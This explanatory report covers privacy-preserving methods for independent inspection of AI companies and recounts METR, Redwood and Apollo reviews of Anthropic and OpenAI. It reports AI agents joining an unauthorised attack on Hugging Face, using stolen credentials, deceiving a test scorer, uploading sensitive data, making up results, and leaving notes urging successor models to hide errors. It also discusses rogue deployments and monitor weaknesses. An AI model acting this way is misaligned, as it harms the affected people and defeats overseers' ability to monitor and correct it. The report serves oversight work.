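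Enclaves could also shut inspectors out. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model inside an enclave, and a similar design published by Anthropic. Such systems are partly meant to hide users' messages from the company that provides the model. If they work as intended, the company will have no readable log to show anyone. An inspector could then learn about real use only through a program that runs inside the enclave from the start, and users would need to know it was there.

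### Analysis that returns only results

An inspector can sometimes learn from the data without reading it. In remote analysis, the inspector writes a program and tests it on invented records with the same layout as the real ones. The operator checks the program and runs it on the real log, and the inspector receives only totals, such as the number of sessions in which an agent used someone else's password. The program can run in an enclave or on the operator's own machines, but in the second case the inspector has to trust that it ran unchanged.

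Even totals can reveal secrets. Suppose the inspector asks how many sessions involved a stolen password last month and gets 412. He asks again, leaving out one hospital, and gets 411. He now knows that the hospital had one such session, without having read it. Differential privacy prevents this by adding a small random error to every answer. If the error is typically about three in either direction, he might get 414 and 409. He can infer very little about the hospital from those answers, but he still has a good estimate of the total.

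The same error can hide a rare fault. If only three sessions in the whole log were serious, the inspector might get an answer of zero or six. He could reduce the error by asking the question 100 times and averaging the answers, but someone trying to learn about the hospital could do the same, which is why the system has to limit the number of questions. Differential privacy works much better for estimating common problems than for finding the few cases an inspector may care about most.

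The program can also use a language model to decide what to count. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a model that judges transcripts of programming agents against written criteria. For each transcript, it reports whether a given kind of misbehaviour occurred, whether that was hard to decide, and whether the case was severe, for instance because the agent was blatant and persistent. An operator could run such a judge on customers' sessions and give the inspector only the verdicts. But if the judge misclassified an agent's use of an approved test server as a break-in, the inspector could not tell from the verdicts alone. He needs to read at least some of the transcripts to know how far to trust the count.

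Cryptographic methods can do similar work without special chips. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. With secure multi-party computation, several parties calculate a joint result while keeping their data hidden from one another. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement about its model without revealing the model. Tlaie and Farrell judged in 2025 that homomorphic encryption was far from ready for modern language models and that nobody knew how well zero-knowledge proofs would scale. They considered enclaves the most promising option, and the Google trial supports that view.

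### Tamper-evident logs

None of these safeguards helps if the operator has already edited the log. A tamper-evident log links each entry to the one before it, so such edits can be detected.

Suppose the log of one night's work has three entries, and the software represents each by a number. A hash function simple enough to compute by hand multiplies the previous hash by 10, adds the new entry's number, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. The chain starts at 0.

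| Entry | Number | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent opens customer file | 12 | 10 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| Agent uses administrator's password | 45 | 10 × 12 + 45 = 165 | 68 |
| Agent merges two records | 30 | 10 × 68 + 30 = 710 | 31 |

The software sends the last hash, 31, to the custodian. If an engineer later deletes the second entry, the last calculation becomes 10 × 12 + 30 = 150, which gives a hash of 53. The custodian still has 31, so anyone who compares the two hashes will know that somebody changed the log. Without that outside copy, the engineer could recalculate the whole chain and nobody could tell. The software also has to send its hashes often, because if it sends one only at midnight, the operator has all day to rewrite that day's entries.

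This toy hash is easy to cheat. The engineer could delete the second entry, change the last number from 30 to 8, and still get 31. Real systems use hash functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a second set of entries with the same hash.

A tamper-evident log can't reveal an event that the software never recorded. If the agent had used the password without the software recording it, the log would have had two entries and a final hash of 53 from the beginning. The custodian would have received 53, and every later check would have succeeded. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems could cover up misbehaviour and urged companies to treat the tools that observe these systems as critical to security.

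To find events missing from an agent's log, an inspector needs a record from another source. The customer database, for example, may keep its own list of logins. If that list has 212 logins by the agent's account and the agent's log has only 211, the log is missing one. The comparison works only if the agent can't edit both records.

Tlaie and Farrell suggest storing such logs on a blockchain, which keeps copies of a chain of hashes on many computers so that no single owner can rewrite it. They acknowledge problems with scaling and integration. With only one operator and one inspector, it would probably be enough for the custodian and the inspector each to keep the latest hash.

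Permanent records can conflict with a user's right to have personal data erased. If the chain contained the conversations, erasing one would break it. The operator can avoid this by storing the text separately and putting only a hash in the chain, computed from the text and a random number. The random number prevents anyone from identifying the text by hashing likely sentences. The operator can then delete the text and the random number without breaking the chain. An inspector would see that an entry had existed but not what it said, so the operator should have to record who deleted the text and why.

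### A key in three parts

An operator that holds one part of a two-part key can block an inspection by withholding it. A method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 avoids this by splitting the key into three shares, any two of which can recover it.

Suppose the secret key is 7. The method hides it as the starting point of a line,

y = 7 + 3x (modulo 11),

where "modulo 11" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The slope, 3, is a random choice that nobody keeps. At x = 1, the line gives 10. At x = 2 it gives 13, which leaves 2, and at x = 3 it gives 16, which leaves 5. The operator receives the first share, 10, the inspector receives the second, 2, and a third body, perhaps a court or a privacy regulator, receives the third, 5.

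If the operator refuses to cooperate, the inspector and the third body can combine their shares to recover the key. The line rises from 2 at x = 2 to 5 at x = 3, so its slope is 3. Going back two steps to x = 0 gives 2 − 2 × 3 = −4, which equals 7 modulo 11, so the key is 7.

The inspector cannot learn the secret from his share alone. He knows that the line passes through 2 at x = 2, but the slope could be any whole number from 0 to 10. A slope of 0 would make the secret 2, a slope of 1 would make it 0, and a slope of 2 would make it 9. All 11 possible secrets remain equally likely. Real systems use an enormous number in place of 11, so nobody could try every possible key.

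Any two of the three holders can open the data, and each pair has a use. The operator and the inspector can open it together for a routine inspection. The operator and the third body can open it without the inspector, for instance to investigate a complaint about him. If each holder is again unavailable 10% of the time, 2.8% of legitimate requests fail, compared with about 19% when there were two holders and both had to agree. The risk of abuse is somewhat greater, however. With the same 5% chance of corruption for each holder, the chance that at least two are corrupt rises from 0.25% to about 0.7%.

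Key splitting protects data only while it stays encrypted. Once two holders have opened a transcript, anyone who copies the text can read it without their approval. Whoever recovers the whole key can also keep it. The holders could reduce these risks by combining their shares inside an enclave and by using a different key for each day's logs, so that opening one day doesn't open the rest. But the operator's service has to handle the conversation before it is encrypted, so the operator could secretly keep a copy. The scheme therefore controls the inspector much better than it controls the operator.

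### Users' conversations

Anyone who reads the internal data of a deployed system is likely to read what users told it. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to help her explain a gap in her employment and mentions that she spent the time in hospital with depression. The model's chain of thought may start by restating all of this. If the model is working as an agent, it may also copy some of it into a file or a search.

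A developer can avoid exposing users by excluding customer data from inspection, as Anthropic does for the METR staff who work inside the company. The inspector can still examine tests and the company's own use of the model, but misses much of the model's real use.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* illustrates what an inspector could miss without customer data. OpenAI tests new models partly through what it calls deployment simulation, in which researchers take real conversations that users had with an older model and have the new model respond instead. In about one in 400 coding tasks from OpenAI's own employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to unapproved services or making up research results. An inspector without customer data could in principle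 check that figure, but not any result that came from customers' conversations. The inspector also couldn't assume that the rate was similar for customers, since OpenAI's employees probably give the model different work and notice different mistakes.

Several methods would let an inspector learn how customers use the AI while exposing less of their data. The table compares these methods under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which covers companies anywhere that offer services to people in the EU. The GDPR requires a lawful basis for any use of personal data, limits that use to what is necessary for its purpose, and sets stricter rules for health data and some other sensitive kinds. The United States has no general federal equivalent, so what an inspector may see there depends more on state laws, industry rules and the company's promises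 to its customers.

| Method | What the inspector reads | Position under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregated analysis | Totals and rates | Totals that identify nobody fall outside the law, but the operator needs a lawful basis for the analysis |
| Removal of identities | Transcripts without names and similar details | The law still applies if the reader could reasonably work out who somebody is |
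| User consent | Full transcripts from users who agree | Consent must be specific and freely given, and users can withdraw it |
| Case-by-case authorisation | Full transcripts of approved sessions | The inspection needs a lawful basis other than consent, such as a legal duty, and can use only what the case requires |

Aggregated analysis exposes users least and can cover the whole log. But inspectors have to know what they want to count, and they can't investigate a surprising total without asking for more data.

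The inspector can read the sessions with identities removed, but the software that removes them makes mistakes. Suppose it catches 99% of identifying details and each transcript contains 20 of them. The chance that at least one survives in a transcript is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, so about 900 of the 5,000 random transcripts in the monthly sample would still contain an identifying detail. Some people are also recognisable without a name, such as the only heart surgeon in a small town. The software may also delete evidence. If it blanks out every password and account name, the inspector can't tell whether the agent used the customer's own password or the administrator's. Consistent labels, such as "Password A, belonging to Person B", would preserve that difference.

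Asking users for consent seems the most respectful method, but those who agree may not be typical. Suppose one session in 1,000 is used to commit fraud. If fraudsters agree to inspection a tenth as often as other users, only about one in 10,000 of the sessions the inspector reads will involve fraud, and the inspector will underestimate the problem about tenfold. Users who consent also discuss people who haven't, such as a doctor's patient or a colleague they are complaining about.

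With case-by-case authorisation, the inspector asks an independent body for permission to read particular sessions and explains why he needs them. METR's July proposal comes close to this. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to keep systematic records of incidents and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would try to establish how an agent's reasoning developed during the incident and whether it deceived anyone. They would need the full text, since neither totals nor a heavily edited transcript would show the order in which the agent considered its options. Most users would never have a stranger read their conversations, but if neither the operator's monitor nor a victim noticed a problem, the inspector would have no grounds to request access.

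An inspector could combine these methods. To investigate agents that use other people's passwords, he could count the suspicious sessions across the whole log, read 50 of them with identities removed, and ask for the full text of the two or three he couldn't explain. He would still need the random sample to find unexpected faults, but it is harder to justify to users because most of those sessions show no sign of a problem. The independent body could approve the sample in advance, limit its size, and require him to read it in a clean room and take away only notes that identify nobody.

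## What have outside inspectors learned from access inside AI companies?

The inspections that AI companies have allowed so far were narrower than that. METR took part in every case described here, sometimes with Redwood Research. Its staff have questioned the people who wrote a company's safety report, studied internal measurements, tested a monitoring system and reconstructed what a large group of agents did. In its reviews of Anthropic's claims about risk, METR has generally accepted the conclusion but objected to some of the evidence.

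### The first reviews of Anthropic's reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it assesses how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. The first, in 2025, covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means that a model acts on its own, against its developer's intentions, in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this might happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data, and concluded that the risk was very low.

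For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR staff read Anthropic's report with and without redactions, a critique by one of Anthropic's own teams, and samples of test data. They asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions their judgement would depend on. They also asked how Anthropic had checked its monitors, how much training might have put pressure on the chain of thought, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist.

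METR agreed that the risk was low. It disagreed mainly over Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a simple misaligned thought might never appear in the chain of thought, so a model could have many such thoughts without the tests revealing them. It considered this unlikely for Opus 4, partly because of the model's limited abilities.

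The review also changed Anthropic's report. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, after Anthropic revised some passages and answered other objections privately. METR compared the redacted report with the original, which ordinary readers could not see, and judged the redactions fair. At METR's request, Anthropic added a summary of some redacted evidence about how its models differed.

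In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and sent the company more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but it had two serious objections. The model might have recognised Anthropic's tests and behaved better in them, and Anthropic's main evidence about what the model could do on its own was a small survey of employees. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

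Some of Anthropic's private answers to METR were more informative than its report. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at finishing a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It then told METR that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected mistakes. Anthropic also disclosed that a scan for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. Its staff had done a basic manual check of those tasks, and METR found this mostly reassuring.

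### A sound conclusion with poor evidence

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report had a section on automated research and development. The worry is that a model able to do research without people could lead to dangerous advances faster than anyone could prepare for them. Anthropic judged it very unlikely that Opus 4.6, or any weaker model it had made, would cause a catastrophe by automating research in some field. METR read the section together with non-public material and published its review in May.

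METR judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had again relied on a survey of its own employees, and METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the questions poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown that people answering such surveys find it hard to judge how much AI helps them.

A small survey can establish only a little. Suppose a company asks 20 employees, chosen at random, whether a model could do a junior researcher's job, and all 20 say no. The company can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 14% of its staff would say yes. Using the employees' answers as evidence of what the model can do also assumes that they judge it correctly. They may all be wrong if most of them have never given it a long research task.

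METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. One answer can matter in a survey meant to detect the first sign of a new ability, because a single yes could come from the only person who has watched the model do the work. A reader of the published summary would probably not have noticed the error.

METR's third objection was to Anthropic's argument itself, which concentrated on whether a model could fully automate research. METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up AI research while people still did part of the work, and that this could contribute to the same danger. A company could therefore judge correctly whether its model can fully automate research and still miss this speedup.

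METR still agreed that the risk was very low, though it said it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. METR agreed because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the research in question, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field. The tests are the stronger reason, since a company that had automated its research might well keep quiet about it.

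This verdict is more useful than a simple pass because an argument that reaches the right conclusion about one model by luck may reach the wrong one about the next. METR recommended a larger survey with more detailed answers and asked Anthropic to report other, earlier signs of progress. METR also reviewed Anthropic's planned changes to the report and, in its updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, again found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion.

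### What the private version contained

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before because the models had begun to reach the top scores on its best tests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's Risk Report using different amounts of information. For the section on misalignment, METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes this review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. For the section on automated research, METR had the internal version and a large amount of other private data.

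In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low. But it thought those models could plausibly have already crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

The two versions of the August report, compared in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), help to explain the difference. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher. But it wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would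 have told readers more.

Anthropic's public statement fairly described its best guess, but left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure Anthropic was. Nothing in the statement would have corrected a reader who took it to mean 1.3. This is probably the clearest case so far of an outsider learning something important that the company knew and the public didn't.

### Measuring how fast Anthropic is moving

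METR also made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw the scores of unreleased models, figures for the computing power used in training, staff surveys and internal documents on research that AI had done by itself.

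| Evidence | Estimated speed compared with that period | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index of test scores | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 | The tests use tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate real improvement |
| The same index, with other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times | The result depends on the choices |
| Scores that include other developers' models | 1.4 times | Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests |
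| Informal staff polls | Staff felt about 12 times as productive | Employees gave quick guesses about their own work |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it | It relies partly on evidence that the public cannot see |

The poll result may not conflict with the others, because a large gain for each employee can produce a much smaller one for the company. Suppose AI makes employees 12 times as fast at half of their work, while the other half, such as waiting for training runs to finish, takes as long as before. Work that used to take 100 days would then take about 54, so the company would move less than twice as fast. METR also treated the polls as very weak evidence.

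METR guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. It was more confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its computing power faster than before.

An outsider working from published models would have got a lower figure than METR's. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave a factor of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that its figure was higher because it included models Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models, which finished training between July and October.

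Even with this access, METR could not settle whether progress would soon run into an obstacle, such as a shortage of data or computing power. It saw no evidence of an important one in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that finding because its understanding changed several times during the eleven weeks as Anthropic gave it more detail. Anthropic also withheld a few pieces of information that it considered too sensitive, according to extracts from METR's report in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

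METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that METR submitted about 100 pages to Anthropic, which redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of Anthropic's speed-up could help other developers go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

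### Four companies in one month

In those reports, METR reviewed arguments that Anthropic had written. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR made the argument itself and applied it to several companies at once. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. The companies also answered questions about how they used AI internally, how they monitored it and how fast it was improving.

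METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It considered whether agents had the means (the skills to set up such a group), the motive (some tendency to try) and the opportunity, which depends on how well the company's safeguards would stop them.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity for a small rogue deployment, but did not have the means to make one robust enough to survive a serious effort to remove it. METR expected this to change considerably within months.

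No single company could have written this report about the industry, because none had access to the others' models and records. The four companies could not veto its publication, which METR describes as an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But each could redact or anonymise its own non-public information, and METR mentioned the redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions.

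A company could also withdraw from the exercise without public announcement at any point before it approved the use of its information. If six companies had joined and the two with the weakest safeguards had left, readers would have seen a report about four companies and not known about the other two. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the findings apply only to companies that were willing to stay.

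METR was unusually open about how its reliance on good relations with the companies affected which redactions it challenged. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim because it could not solidly defend the claim and did not think it especially relevant. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. The report is therefore fairly good evidence about the general level of risk in early 2026, but poor evidence about which company was the most careless. A customer choosing a supplier, or a regulator deciding whom to visit first, would mainly want to know how the companies compare.

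### Seven seconds a message

Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the July attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI first offered two days, then invited them back twice when the data turned out to have gaps. They focused on the week from 7 to 13 July.

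The agents were taking a test of hacking skills and were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents had mainly wanted to find out how the test would score them. The agents sometimes tried to deceive the automated scorer, but they rarely seemed to try to hide from people.

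Three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144 hours, or about seven seconds for each message or file, with no time left for the agents' private reasoning. They therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, which cost OpenAI roughly $400,000 at its normal prices.

Mother Jones, an American magazine whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, quotes the investigators as saying that AI agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' analyses were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

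One particularly worrying mistake concerned an agent in the attack that had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description. The AI agent that analysed the record did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had another AI agent check the analysis, and it erred further in the same direction. It suggested that, because other agents had approved the plan, the first analysis had made the behaviour sound too serious.

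The investigators did most of the analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a small part in the attack. They saw no sign that it lied. But a model may tend to excuse behaviour similar to its own, and using more copies of it would not remove that bias.

These errors matter more for some findings than for others. Suppose 700 of the 1,200 agents joined the attack, and an AI reader recognises 95% of them and wrongly accuses 5% of the rest. It would report 665 correct cases and 25 false ones, for a total of 690, which is close to the actual 700. Now suppose only ten agents tried to deceive people, and the reader recognises half of them and wrongly accuses 1% of the others. It would report 17 agents, 12 of them falsely. The investigators could read those 17 records themselves and clear the 12 innocent agents, but they would not learn about the five guilty ones the reader missed.

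The finding that several hundred agents took part is therefore fairly reliable. Descriptions of what particular agents did are also reliable if a person read the original record. The finding that agents rarely tried to hide from people is much less certain, because it depends on an AI reader noticing deception, which the reader in the example failed to describe properly. A person can check this finding by reading a random sample of the records that the AI reader cleared. But if they read the records of 100 agents and found nothing wrong, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate was no higher than about 3%. Among 1,200 agents, that could still leave about 35 unnoticed.

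The investigators also had to answer a fixed list of questions, which did not include whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. They could not question the model mainly responsible because OpenAI had shut it down and blocked access to it after the incident. So they could study what it had written but could not test whether changing its instructions would change its behavior.

Even so, the public learned a good deal from six days' work, including how unreliable the reading had been. A company describing its own investigation would have had little reason to stress that unreliability. OpenAI has since agreed to longer assessments by METR and three other groups.

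### Repairs that nobody outside has checked

Two escorted researchers tested OpenAI's monitoring on behalf of METR and Redwood Research between 21 July and 11 August. They studied the system as it stood at the start of that period, but OpenAI was already expanding it, so some of their results may have been out of date before they left.

The researchers found several previously unknown weaknesses in the monitoring. METR (2026) reports that one of its staff had also found such weaknesses during some weeks inside Anthropic. The researchers gave OpenAI a 61-page report, but the public received only a broad summary on 22 October, about ten weeks after the exercise ended. CNA reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary and that METR and Redwood, unlike in some earlier evaluations, could not independently disclose those redactions.

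It makes sense to keep the details of such weaknesses secret, at least until someone has repaired them, because an attacker could use the 61 pages as instructions and a future model might learn from them in training. A short summary after a delay is a reasonable compromise, although readers could have learned how serious the weaknesses were without learning how to exploit them.

OpenAI told the two organisations that it had repaired every weakness affecting the safeguards it uses in practice, but they had not verified this when they published. OpenAI's engineers had good reason to make the repairs and probably made most of them well, but an engineer can easily block the exact route a tester used and leave a similar one open. If five repairs each had an independent 90% chance of being complete, the chance that all five were complete would be about 59%.

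The two researchers could have checked the repairs on a second visit by trying the original weaknesses again and then looking for close variations. This would probably have taken much less time than finding the original weaknesses did. Readers of the summary can at least learn that the weaknesses existed and that only OpenAI has vouched for the repairs. They could not have learned either fact from OpenAI's own statement that the findings had "helped strengthen safeguards".

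## Who decides what embedded evaluators may see and publish?

Most of those inspections were short visits, and the company and the inspectors had to agree on new terms each time. On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised a more lasting arrangement. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic would let outsiders examine its safety practices permanently. According to The Indian Express, Amodei wanted these embedded evaluators to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether models behave as intended, both during and after training. He also expected companies to agree on common standards more easily if evaluators could verify what each was doing.

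Altman replied the same day. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he called independent evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would adopt it too.

"Employee-like" access is a loose standard, because most employees of a large company can't open every file. But an employee can usually ask a colleague for a missing file or hear about a problem over lunch, without needing permission to talk.

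### The argument over publication

Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which relies on unnamed sources, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication as of 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently become more flexible with some evaluators.

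To stop evaluators from taking secrets to competitors, the companies discussed having employees watch them work and banning anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Those employees would soon learn what an evaluator suspected. If the ban applied to whole organisations, METR could no longer work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the public would lose one of the few groups able to compare the two companies.

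Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information.

A company that gives up the right to approve an evaluator's report can still control much of what readers learn. Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If "confidential" covers everything the evaluator learns inside the company, that clause is almost a veto. The definition also matters because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger, as with a new training method that makes a model harder to monitor.

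### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic published its terms for outside evaluators on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluator. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can redact their reports and they can challenge the redactions in public. Those in the top tier have access like an employee's and publication rights similar to the middle tier's.

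METR was the only evaluator in the top tier when Anthropic announced the scheme. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom to publish afterwards. A trial period is reasonable when neither side knows the other, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to avoid upsetting Anthropic in a review that may decide whether it moves up a tier. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, and negotiating with others, including Hugging Face.

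According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, METR's six staff have the employee-like access described earlier, and Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who study alignment risks.

The three exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information such as lawyers' advice, and the models' architecture, meaning how Anthropic arranges their layers and connections. Reuters reports that all three are off limits to METR, but CNA and UA.News list them as grounds for redaction. Information that METR can read but not publish can still affect its conclusions, and METR can tell readers that something is missing. METR may not know what it has missed if it can't read the information at all.

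The architecture could matter a great deal because some designs, such as looped Transformers, can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. An evaluator who couldn't see an Anthropic model's architecture would have to look for this indirectly, for example by measuring how well the model solves long problems when it isn't allowed to write out its steps.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can redact METR's reports. METR may then describe the kind of information removed and say whether it agrees with the removal, as long as it doesn't reveal the information. For example, when Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the speed of Anthropic's research, readers learned that stronger evidence existed but couldn't check it. A public objection from METR would embarrass Anthropic, which probably discourages careless redactions, but Anthropic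 makes the final decision on each one.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for what it called a first phase. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, depending on their task. The list includes source code, training and test data, monitoring systems, discussions with staff, and checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training).

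| Assessor | Question | Access | Length | Contact with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Selected models and checkpoints, code, training data, monitoring records | Four months | People OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others | Two reports, after redaction |
| Goodfire | Can analysing a model's internals help OpenAI monitor and correct its training? | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | None reported | No terms reported | Some findings, as the work goes on |
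| METR | What misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run did its tests and monitors miss? | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | None reported | No terms reported | After redaction |
| Transluce | What do OpenAI's own alignment tests miss? | Models and safety documents OpenAI has approved | None reported | People OpenAI has approved | After redaction |

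Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Its team of six will assess four claims about subversion, which here means a model covertly working against its developer's intentions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the claims: training did not reward subversion, demanding tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it during internal use, and OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Assessing these claims is somewhat urgent because OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving notes for future versions, advising them to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

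To test the first claim, Apollo needs to see what training rewarded. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will receive the results of reinforcement learning runs, including the rewards and any available reasoning. It can also query checkpoints. If a model starts hiding its errors halfway through training, Apollo could compare the checkpoints before and after the change and check what the grader rewarded in between. Tests on the finished model alone would show only that it hides errors.

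This is close to what Apollo wanted. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) proposed that outsiders study checkpoints, training records and reward signals, as well as how the developer responded to warning signs. OpenAI's terms cover much of that material, but only for agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may also withhold information for technical reasons, for security or to protect intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold data simply because it is unfavourable, but Apollo will find this hard to check, since an embarrassing document may also contain a trade secret.

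METR has more freedom to choose what to investigate. Within the chosen training run, it can set its own priorities, search the records and experiment with ways to make the model misbehave. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to a second test of its monitors, which could let METR check the repairs OpenAI reported after the first.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what a model's internal numbers mean. It is the least like an inspector, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve the models. Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. The work may be valuable for safety, but someone who helps correct a training run is partly responsible for the result and shouldn't certify it.

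### When an employee tells Apollo something

Apollo can't publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, meaning a formal confirmation that the information is true. (This has nothing to do with the attestation of a secure chip.)

Suppose an engineer mentions that her team switched off a monitor for a weekend. Apollo can't report this on her word alone, but it can ask OpenAI to confirm it or check the monitoring records for a gap. If Apollo finds a gap, it can publish the finding, subject to the usual redactions. If it finds none and OpenAI declines to confirm the shutdown, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

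A rule like this protects the company from gossip and honest mistakes. Apollo could misunderstand the engineer, as the inspector in the earlier example misunderstood "side door", or the engineer could be wrong about which monitor failed. Asking for a second source is ordinary good practice in journalism and auditing.

However, the second source may be the company under inspection. Apollo can look for its own proof only in the models, records and dates its agreement covers. If the crash affected a model outside the agreement, Apollo may have nothing to search. Readers would then learn that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, without knowing whether it was trivial or serious.

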